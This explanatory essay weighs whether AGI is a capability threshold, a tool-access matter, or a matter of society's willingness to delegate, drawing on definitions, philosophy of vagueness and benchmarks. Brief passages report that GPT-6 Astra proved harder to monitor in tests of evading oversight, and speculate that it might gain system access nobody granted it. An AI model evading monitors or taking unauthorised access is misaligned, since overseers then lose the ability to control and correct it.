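# Is artificial general intelligence a capability threshold or a matter of society's trust in AI systems?

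## The dispute and the origin of the term

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, broadly, an AI system with the range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers, companies and commentators interpret that definition differently, so they disagree about whether AGI exists yet. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). On its launch page, OpenAI quoted praise for Astra from ARC Prize, a foundation whose test of machine intelligence the model had just nearly completed. But ARC Prize wrote in its own account, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

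There are four positions in the dispute. On the capability view, a system is AGI if it reaches some level of ability, whether or not anyone uses or trusts it. On the tool-access view, existing models already have the needed ability and become AGI once someone gives them suitable tools, memory and access. On the trust view, AGI arrives when people are willing to delegate work and decisions to AI systems, rather than when the systems reach a measured level of ability. The fourth position is that there is no threshold worth naming.

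People hold that last position for different reasons. In Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik said that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that cognitive abilities trade off against each other. Young children learn fast and flexibly because their minds are changing quickly, but the same changes make them poor long-term planners. This is an argument against general intelligence as a single faculty, but a weaker one against the idea of a single system that does many kinds of work well. The writer Jasmine Sun objects, for more practical reasons, to organising attention around a threshold. In *agi (disambiguation)*, she points out that AI discovered new proteins before it could count the letters in "strawberry", and compares the wait for AGI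 to the fixation on "tipping points" in climate debates, where people argue over the date of the catastrophe while the damage accumulates. One could accept all of this and still believe that a threshold exists somewhere.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The phrase already appears in his abstract for the meeting. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories would let a state multiply its arsenal in days or even hours, and that evenly matched rivals would feel pressure to strike first. He saw advanced AI as a second route to the same danger. Armies and factories had always needed people, who tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse, and doing without them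 would still require "a general replacement for the human brain."

Gubrud therefore defined AGI by the human work it could replace. He meant systems that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise call for a human mind. He did not require consciousness. The last condition concerns what a system can do, so a system able to run a mine or plan a battle would meet it even if nobody trusted it to do so. This first definition therefore fits the capability view. However, Gubrud thought it likely that AI systems would develop in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence" without crossing a clear threshold.

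The researchers who made the term common had not read him. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book of chapters on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, and they needed a title. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name, but he preferred it to "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, because that phrase implied that programs like the chess computer Deep Blue were "weak", which seemed a needless insult. "Strong AI" also had a separate meaning in philosophy, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The new name also appealed because it recalled the "g factor", the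 general ability that psychologists have inferred from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

The participants remember the dates differently. Pei Wang, a computer scientist in the same circle, writes that work on the book began in 2001 and that it came out in 2006. His account is in Wang (2007), *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates. Goertzel gives "2002 or so" for the title and 2005 for publication. The book is usually cited as Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), *Artificial general intelligence*, and in it the editors state that this body of work had no name before and that "we christen it" AGI. Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, told Morhardt in an interview that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together, which is compatible with Legg having proposed it. Dictionary.com's entry for *artificial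 general intelligence* dates the first record to 2005–10, at least eight years too late if Gubrud's use counts. Goertzel met Gubrud at the 2009 AGI conference according to the interview in Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, but at the "Second AGI Conference in 2010" according to Goertzel's own page. The conferences began in 2008 and took place every year, so the second was in 2009 and the later date is probably a slip. Despite these discrepancies, the order of events is clear. Gubrud used the term in 1997, it was independently reinvented in about 2002, and the book appeared some years after that.

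The name contrasted with narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as Deep Blue, which could beat the world's best chess player but do nothing else. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that those who adopted the term wanted to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as "a pejorative" because it divided her colleagues into those doing the important work and those wasting their time on games, though some of the games research later proved very important. Both descriptions seem fair. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that many researchers had been hiding their interest in general intelligence to protect their reputations, and acknowledged that a main goal of his campaign was to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects.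 About 40 people attended a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and the annual conference followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009.

This community never agreed on what the term meant. The definition from Goertzel's book, which Sun quotes, requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" along with the ability to solve varied problems and to learn to solve ones that were unknown when the system was built. Gubrud's earlier definition did not require self-understanding. Wang lists several rival readings of the "G" alone, including that a system can solve every problem humans can solve, and that it has the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience." A system that cannot do a job today but could learn it in a week fails on the first reading and may pass on the second. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence is totally general.

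Companies then adopted the term, partly through the people who had coined it. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, where he became "Chief AGI Scientist". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) set this definition beside Brockman's announcement. The definition is closer in spirit to Gubrud's than to Goertzel's, since it again tests whether a machine can replace human labour. But it also requires autonomy, which is how far a system acts without human approval of its steps. That depends partly on the system and partly on what people allow, so what otherwise looks like a pure test of ability also depends on permission. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" because he finds "AGI" too religious and too close to science fiction.

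The term's meaning changed as more people used it. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could "grease a car" as well as read Shakespeare. When robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, Mitchell says, common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. But the expected level of ability rose. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, a machine far beyond any human. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate, so by that reckoning AGI arrived several years ago.

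### Model, harness, agent and benchmark

One of the jobs OpenAI lists for Astra is filling out a draft tax return from a W-2, the form on which an American employer reports a worker's wages for the year and the tax withheld. This is a useful example because most adults know what it's like to do a tax return, pay someone else to do it, and worry afterwards that it was wrong.

The model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces an output, usually more text. Given the figures from a W-2, a good model can produce the right entry for each line of a tax return. But on its own it can't open the tax authority's website, keep last year's return on file or press a button. The harness is the software around the model that makes these actions possible. It passes the model a picture of the screen, converts the model's output into clicks and keystrokes, stores notes between steps,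 and limits which accounts the system can access. An agent is a model in a harness, pursuing a goal over many steps. An agent preparing the return might find the W-2 in an email folder, come across a bank letter showing interest that the taxpayer has to declare, look up the rule, and stop to ask about a child who moved out in June.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. For tax returns, it might consist of a hundred invented households, each with a correct return that accountants prepared in advance. The scoring rule can greatly affect the result. Suppose each return has 40 lines and an agent gets 99 in every 100 lines right. It earns 99% if the score is the share of correct lines, but only about 67% if the score is the share of returns without any error (0.99 to the 40th power, assuming the errors are independent). The harness can affect a score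 just as much. On ARC Prize's test, Astra scored at most 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another that preserved more of the model's earlier reasoning.

People who hold the four positions would judge this job differently. Someone who holds the capability view will ask whether the system can do returns correctly, and then whether it can also do most of the other things a competent person does, because one task proves little about generality. A defender of the tool-access view will say that if a model knows the tax rules but cannot reach the website, the obstacle is the missing login. Someone who holds the trust view will ask whether taxpayers let the agent sign and send their returns unread. That requires delegation, which means handing over a task together with the authority and access needed to do it, and trust, which means relying on the agent without checking each result. Someone who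 sees no threshold worth naming will report only how many returns come out right, at what cost and with what kinds of error.

### What current systems can do

By September 2026 the tax agent was no longer hypothetical. Franzen writes that Astra works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, so developers need not build a special connection for each application. Fried describes a video demonstration in which it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while handling other errands, such as booking a tennis court. OpenAI also says that it can lay out a printed circuit board and that it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. A company's demonstrations show that a system can do a task, but they provide little evidence of how often it fails. ARC Prize's measurements are independent of OpenAI and in one respect more surprising.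 The foundation had expected people to keep their advantage in learning an unfamiliar game with few moves, but Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. Those games have fixed rules and definite goals, though, which most jobs do not.

Two of the researchers who shaped the early AGI community are not persuaded that AGI has arrived. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. Both are judging ability, as is Agüera y Arcas, but he reaches the opposite conclusion and says AI crossed the threshold years ago.

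Amelia Glaese, a research vice president at OpenAI, told reporters at the launch that the more a model does on its own, the more its makers need to be able to trust it, Fried reports. Her claim that growing ability makes trust necessary is weaker than the trust view, which holds that trust is part of what AGI is. Astra was the first model OpenAI had put in its "critical" category for cybersecurity, meaning that it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious.

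## Three things "threshold" can mean

*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) recounts that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing where he welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Whether it is odd to announce crossing a fuzzy line depends on what "threshold" means. People use the word for a sharp line, a vague boundary, or a jump in effects.

A rising river can have all three. The authorities draw a sharp line when they call any level above, say, five metres a flood, so 4.99 metres doesn't count. Residents use a vague boundary when they call the river "high", which is clearly true in some weeks and clearly false in others, with days in between when nobody could say. The top of the levee marks a jump in effects, because another ten centimetres of water makes little difference below it but enters people's homes above it.

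These three senses don't have to coincide. The official flood height may not correspond to anything in particular on the ground, and water comes over the levee at its lowest point, whatever the gauge reads. In arguments about AGI, people often argue against a threshold in one sense and believe they have refuted a threshold in another.

### The heap

The most common mistake of this kind is to conclude that, because nobody can say exactly where AGI begins, there is no such thing. An ancient puzzle shows what is wrong with this reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. Adding a single grain can't make the difference, so two grains don't make a heap either, and neither do three. After 999,999 such steps, it follows that a million grains don't make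 a heap, which is absurd. The argument also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, and removing a single grain can't make the difference, then one grain is a heap.

The puzzle needs an ordered series of cases, each barely different from the next, and a word that clearly applies at one end and clearly doesn't at the other. On the capability view, it is easy to build such a series for AGI. It could be a thousand systems, each able to do one more kind of mental work than the one before, starting with a chess program, which is not AGI. No single extra skill, such as filling in tax returns, seems enough to turn a system that isn't AGI into one that is. This reasoning implies that the thousandth system, which can do all the mental work that people do, isn't AGI either, just as the same reasoning implies that nobody is tall, old or bald.

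Most philosophers who work on vagueness think that the argument contains an error, though they disagree about where. Some, including Timothy Williamson, hold that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, which even defenders of the theory grant is hard to believe. They think the way speakers use the word fixes the number, but in too complicated a way for anyone to work it out. Supervaluationists instead consider every reasonable way of making a word precise. They count a sentence as true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. This gives sensible results for definitions of AGI that test ability. "Deep Blue is AGI" is false, the same claim about a machine that did all human mental work superbly would be true, and the claim about Astra may be neither. A drastic response is to conclude that vague words are incoherent or apply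 to nothing, and someone who rejects AGI only because it lacks a sharp boundary has to accept that conclusion.

The paradox can be used to defend a distinction but not to establish one, which requires clear cases on both sides. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives two for baldness: Picasso was bald and the Count of Monte Cristo was not. Piles of wheat can also be ordered by their number of grains, but AI systems differ in range, skill, reliability and speed of learning, and people weigh these differently. Two people might therefore rank the same systems in different orders, and vagueness wouldn't be the reason. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, is untroubled by the lack of a crisp definition of AGI. He points out that biologists have no crisp definition of "life" either, yet they study viruses and build organisms that mix lifelike and lifeless parts.

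Anyone can draw a sharp line, but it is hard to draw one where something important happens. In the comments on *AGI is Here*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, one reader proposes that a system is AGI only if it can do every computer task that a typical person can do, so a single failure would make it narrow. Another reader answers that the few things a system still couldn't do wouldn't seem to matter much, and that people would be tempted to call it AGI anyway.

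Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares reaching AGI to driving into the Bay Area, because people disagree more about whether they have arrived as they get closer. A driver in Nevada knows which way to go and that she isn't there yet, but in the suburbs her passengers begin to argue. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, another LessWrong post, makes the same point with a holiday in New York. From far away the direction is obvious, but closer in, people ask whether the plan was for the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and which seats. The post infers from the current disagreement that AGI must be close.

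Disagreement over what AGI means is poor evidence that it has arrived, because the researchers who popularised the term disagreed about its meaning when no system was anywhere near it. Disagreement about whether a particular system qualifies is better evidence, since nobody seriously argued that Deep Blue was AGI. But companies with a product to sell can also provoke that kind of disagreement.

Little changes for a driver who enters the Bay Area. A commenter on *AGI is Here* relays a different comparison from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which friends climb a mountain into cloud. They can't say exactly when they entered the cloud, but once inside they should rope themselves together, and it would be foolish to wait until they agree on where the cloud began.

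### Kinds that exist by acceptance

Money, unlike a river or a cloud, depends on what people think of it. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle explained such things with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". Certain pieces of printed paper (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C). They are money because people collectively accept them as money, not because of the paper's chemistry, and if everyone stopped for good they would be only paper. People accept a general rule about what counts as money, so they can still be wrong about a particular note, as when every shopkeeper takes a forgery.

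On the capability view, whether a system is AGI does not depend on whether people accept it. People choose where to draw the line, but their choice doesn't change what the system can do, just as setting a legal blood-alcohol limit doesn't change how drunk a driver is. The same is true on the tool-access view, except that the ability belongs to a model together with its harness. Someone has to supply the logins and permissions, so human decisions help determine whether the complete system exists.

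On the trust view, AGI could depend on people in two ways. A system could be AGI because people treat it as AGI, just as banknotes are money because people treat them as money. Or AGI could arrive once enough people are willing to hand over work and decisions to AI systems, whatever they call those systems. AGI would then be more like a recession, which consists of what people do but can begin before anyone notices. The trust view usually defines AGI in this second way, by willingness to delegate, so neither a company's announcement nor the public's refusal to use the word would determine whether AGI had arrived.

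People who see no threshold worth naming think that "AGI" names no useful kind, natural or social. Yet the term did work somewhat like money in an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which attached legal consequences to whatever the parties would count as AGI. Siegler notes that when a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

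### "AGI is not a milestone"

The best-known case against a jump in effects comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In May 2025, when several commentators were calling OpenAI's model o3 a kind of AGI, they argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and because it changed the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

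They expect no sudden impact because diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, is slow. Before a capable model changes how accountants work, someone has to build a product around it, firms have to train staff and reorganise, and lawmakers have to adapt the rules. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, though it lasted remarkably long. They argue that diffusion also matters more than invention in rivalry between countries. Knowledge of how to build models leaks quickly, so the country that reaches AGI first would keep its lead only briefly, and the larger gains would go to whichever country put the technology to better use.

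Their argument about danger is separate. They say that capability belongs to the system, while power, the ability to change its surroundings, depends on what people allow it to do. In Amodei's description of "powerful AI", proving theorems is a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments are powers that someone has to grant. They conclude that no level of capability makes control impossible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the longer Knight First Amendment Institute essay behind this one, they argue that businesses have strong incentives to keep oversight in place. The argument about danger seems to me the weaker half of their case.

 

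A system that can find unknown flaws in well-protected computers, as OpenAI believes Astra potentially can, might gain access that nobody granted it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that no definition of AGI can give people what they want from it, because people care about AGI's effects but have to define it by properties of the system, which are only loosely connected to those effects. OpenAI's definition, that AGI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, which no laboratory test of the system could reveal. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to check, and those based on benchmarks encourage companies to build systems that score well on them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise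 AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's declaration would give businesses, policymakers and safety researchers no reason to act.

The declarations of September 2026 fit this prediction. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that month that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither he nor Brockman named a definition or a test. But their statements may have been of so little use because of that omission. If a company announced that its system had kept the books of fifty firms for a year with fewer errors than their accountants, other firms would have a reason to act, whether or not anyone called the system AGI.

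### Why the human level might matter

Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), concedes that generality and ability are both matters of degree, so any cut-off is arbitrary. He still thinks the human level is the natural place to draw the line, because a system that can do almost everything a person can do could work independently, more like an addition to the labour force than a tool that makes its users more productive. Such a system could also do scientific research, including research on AI, and Todd thinks this might compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. Electricity, computers and the internet left economic growth at about 2% a year, but he thinks true AGI could raise it.

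The last few abilities might matter so much because any work left to people limits total output. Suppose an agent does 95% of the work on a tax return and an accountant does the rest. However fast the agent is, each accountant can complete at most 20 times as many returns as before (1 ÷ 0.05), and a firm that wants to do more has to hire more accountants. At 99% the limit is 100 times. At 100% the supply of accountants no longer limits the firm, which can grow by running more copies of the agent. There is no sharp line, but the limit rises very steeply near the end. Automating the first half of the job only doubles the limit, and so does going from 99% to 99.5%.

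Narayanan and Kapoor's medical example suggests that the last few per cent may have nothing to do with ability. If the law requires an accountant's signature, or clients insist on a person they can blame, a more capable agent won't remove the limit. People also move into work that machines don't yet do, so what counts as "most economically valuable work" keeps changing.

Goertzel considers the human level arbitrary, according to Calum Chace in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*. An infinitely general system could achieve any computable goal in any computable environment, and humans fall far short of that. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. People differ in upbringing, education and access to tools, so "human-level" has no fixed reference point, and the paper calls it a "sociological comparison". One of Todd's readers points out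 that a mathematician with good software can do far more than the same mathematician with pencil and paper.

But Chace writes that Goertzel also agrees that the human level is an important yardstick for economists and sociologists, though not for mathematicians like himself. Todd needs little more than that, because his argument is about economics. Employers design jobs around what people can do, so a machine that matches people can fill jobs that already exist.

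Goertzel does believe in a different threshold. His "core AGI hypothesis" is that creating systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is "qualitatively different" from creating narrower ones. Crossing this threshold would mean building a different kind of system, however its abilities compared with people's. He acknowledges that researchers are far from agreeing on this, and that many who came to AGI through the success of neural networks expect to get there by small improvements. He also expects that a machine able to match people at everything would already be far better than them at many things. If so, it could acquire the last human ability long after its largest effects have begun.

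### What evidence would favour each side

The two sides come closest to agreeing on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build more capable successors. In the AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that it might cause some discontinuities and called for early warning systems, but they added that a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself in this way, or the reverse. Todd likewise thinks AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and he put the chance of this happening before 2029 at about 25%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls fully automated AI research a "Rubicon" beyond which the future is nearly impossible to forecast (*Import AI 455*, 2026). If they are right, the biggest jump in AI's effects may come at a point that the usual definitions of AGI don't mark.

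In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) maintain that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. They apply this even to self-improving AI, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, and it can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan (2026) was more guarded in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote from July. He defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, but still held that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

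*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the most extreme form of self-improvement, in which capability heads towards infinity at a finite date, and finds it harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. The outcome depends mainly on how long each AI system takes to produce its successor. If each generation brings a finite gain, an infinite gain needs infinitely many generations, and these fit into a finite period only if they shorten fast enough. If generations take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, halving each time, the total never exceeds 24 months. If they take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, with the nth taking 12/n months, they also shrink towards zero, but the total grows without limit. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a few weeks, the extreme case is impossible. However, the paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential without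 reaching infinity at any finite date, and that would be enough for Todd's argument.

The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying snippets of code from chatbots to using agents that write entire files. AGI Society notes that within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model generated the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it. Todd had written earlier in the year that AI was weaker than human experts at novel research, so an important item on his list of missing abilities now looks out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a shortage of new findings is not what holds science back. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that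 the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement and that humans still chose the research goals.

The two sides make different predictions about timing. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI will transform industries at very different times, depending on their rules, customers and tolerance for error, and a new model will not cause a sudden change across all of them. If Todd is right, once systems can do nearly all human work, many industries should change within a short period, and growth should rise well above 2%. It may take years of growth figures to settle the matter. For AI research, Todd suggests a quicker test, which is to ask whether progress at a laboratory would slow more if it stopped using its AI systems or if it fired all its human researchers.

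## Definitions by capability, and what they say of current systems

People who hold the capability view have to decide which people to compare a system with, which tasks count, and how to combine its strong results with its weak ones. The best-known definitions differ on all three, so a system can meet one definition but not another.

### Success in every possible environment

The most abstract definition makes no comparison with people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to any machine or animal. Shane Legg had suggested the term AGI a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter had worked out a mathematical theory of an ideal learner. They ruled out anything like an IQ score, because an IQ only places someone within a group, and the abilities of machines could differ enormously and change with every new technology. They define intelligence as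 an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. An environment, μ, is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The set E contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

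K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives each environment a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight and adds up the results.

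The measure needs weights because there are infinitely many environments, which can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple ones by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best. For example, people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to link intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. A real office, with its clients, colleagues and regulations, would take an enormously long program to describe, so under this weighting success there would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

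The formula captures generality. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, and a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. However, no program can calculate K exactly for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The formula also sets no threshold for AGI, so it could show that one system is more intelligent than another without showing that either is AGI.

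### Percentiles of skilled adults

Legg later helped write a definition that does compare machines with people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems by generality and performance. A system is either narrow or general, and a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has five levels above "No AI", the level of a pocket calculator.

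| Level | Performance required | A narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

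A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" because it wrote competent short essays and simple code but was weaker at most other things. They think "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached, fits most earlier definitions best. A system qualifies for a level once it has demonstrated the ability, even if law or custom prevents anyone from using the system. They put autonomy on a separate scale.

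The second level is harder to reach than it looks, because each percentile refers only to adults who have the skill. Testers would compare a system's English prose, for example, with that of fluent, literate people. Taken literally, the definition requires a Competent AGI to translate as well as the median translator, prepare tax returns as well as the median accountant, and do the same in most other skilled fields, which no individual person could do.

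Morris and colleagues also decline to specify how many tasks count as "most". They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They don't propose a benchmark, but they say any future one should let testers keep adding tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) raise another objection in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, that generality comes in more than two degrees. They propose five, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's degree depends on how many tasks it has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

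Google DeepMind has since tried to make the comparison measurable. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. They would give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is a less demanding comparison than one with skilled professionals. They would report a system's percentile for each faculty instead of a single total. Several faculties, including attention and learning, still lack good tests.

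They say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. But most people are not above the median in everything. If the ten faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would be. The faculties are correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only about one person in eleven would pass, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

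### Ten domains and two ways to add them up

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. Many of the tasks are ordinary, such as recalling the gist of a story, keeping a musical beat, and knowing what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete. Physical skills and specialised professional knowledge don't count.

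In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5, then one of the newest models, 57%. GPT-5 earned the full 10% for mathematics and the full 10% for reading and writing, but nothing for storing long-term memories. In August 2026 their website still listed only those two models, so there is no official score for any current system. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article by two of the same researchers, says that other people may mean something else by AGI, but that a precise definition at least makes it possible to compare forecasts.

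A single total can hide a serious weakness. Suppose testers score two imaginary systems in each domain as a percentage of a well-educated adult's score, capped at 100.

| Domain | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 100 | 80 |
| Reading and writing | 100 | 80 |
| Mathematics | 100 | 80 |
| Reasoning | 95 | 80 |
| Working memory | 90 | 80 |
| Storing long-term memories | 10 | 80 |
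| Retrieving memories | 90 | 80 |
| Vision | 90 | 80 |
| Hearing | 95 | 80 |
| Speed | 100 | 80 |
| **Average** | **87** | **80** |
| **Minimum** | **10** | **80** |

If AGI requires an average score of at least 85, only A qualifies. If it requires at least 75 in every domain, only B does. If it requires 75 in most domains, which is closer to the rule in *Levels of AGI*, both do. As a tax adviser, A would be more accurate about the rules than B, but it would not retain what a client told it from one year to the next. She would have to explain her divorce again each spring, and A would repeat the mistake she had corrected the year before.

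Hendrycks and colleagues in effect use both rules, a minimum for AGI itself and an average for scores below 100%. No domain can contribute more than 10%, so a system can reach 100% only by earning full marks in all ten, and extra ability in mathematics can't make up for a missing memory. A score of 57% doesn't mean that 57% of the work is done, since the last domain could take longer than the other nine. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) applies a minimum throughout. A system's score for each family of abilities is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and it reaches a level only by passing a threshold in every family.

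The minimum is the better guide for an employer who wants to replace a worker entirely, because one missing ability can keep the job from getting done. But it is a harsher standard than most people would apply to each other. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, David Duffy compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages memory. He doesn't think such deficits stop a person from being generally intelligent.

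### Paid work

OpenAI's charter has the simplest wording, requiring only that highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The comparison is presumably with people who do the work for a living, and the tasks are whatever customers and employers pay for. But the charter doesn't say whether "most" is measured by hours, wages or something else. Suppose an economy has 100 people who all work the same hours. Sixty earn $30,000 a year in jobs that a system can't do, and forty earn $100,000 in jobs that it does better than they do. The system outperforms humans at 40% of the work measured by hours, but at 69% measured by wages.

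It is also unclear whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues think it probably doesn't, because OpenAI shut down its robotics research in 2021. They like that the charter concerns results rather than how a system achieves them, but point out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear market price. They place the charter's standard at about their fourth level, Virtuoso, well above what many other people mean by AGI.

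The Remote Labor Index comes closer than most benchmarks to testing the charter's definition. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and the data company Scale AI built it from real freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or roughly 25 hours and $600 each. An agent does each project from start to finish, and evaluators judge whether the result meets the standard a client would expect from a professional. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

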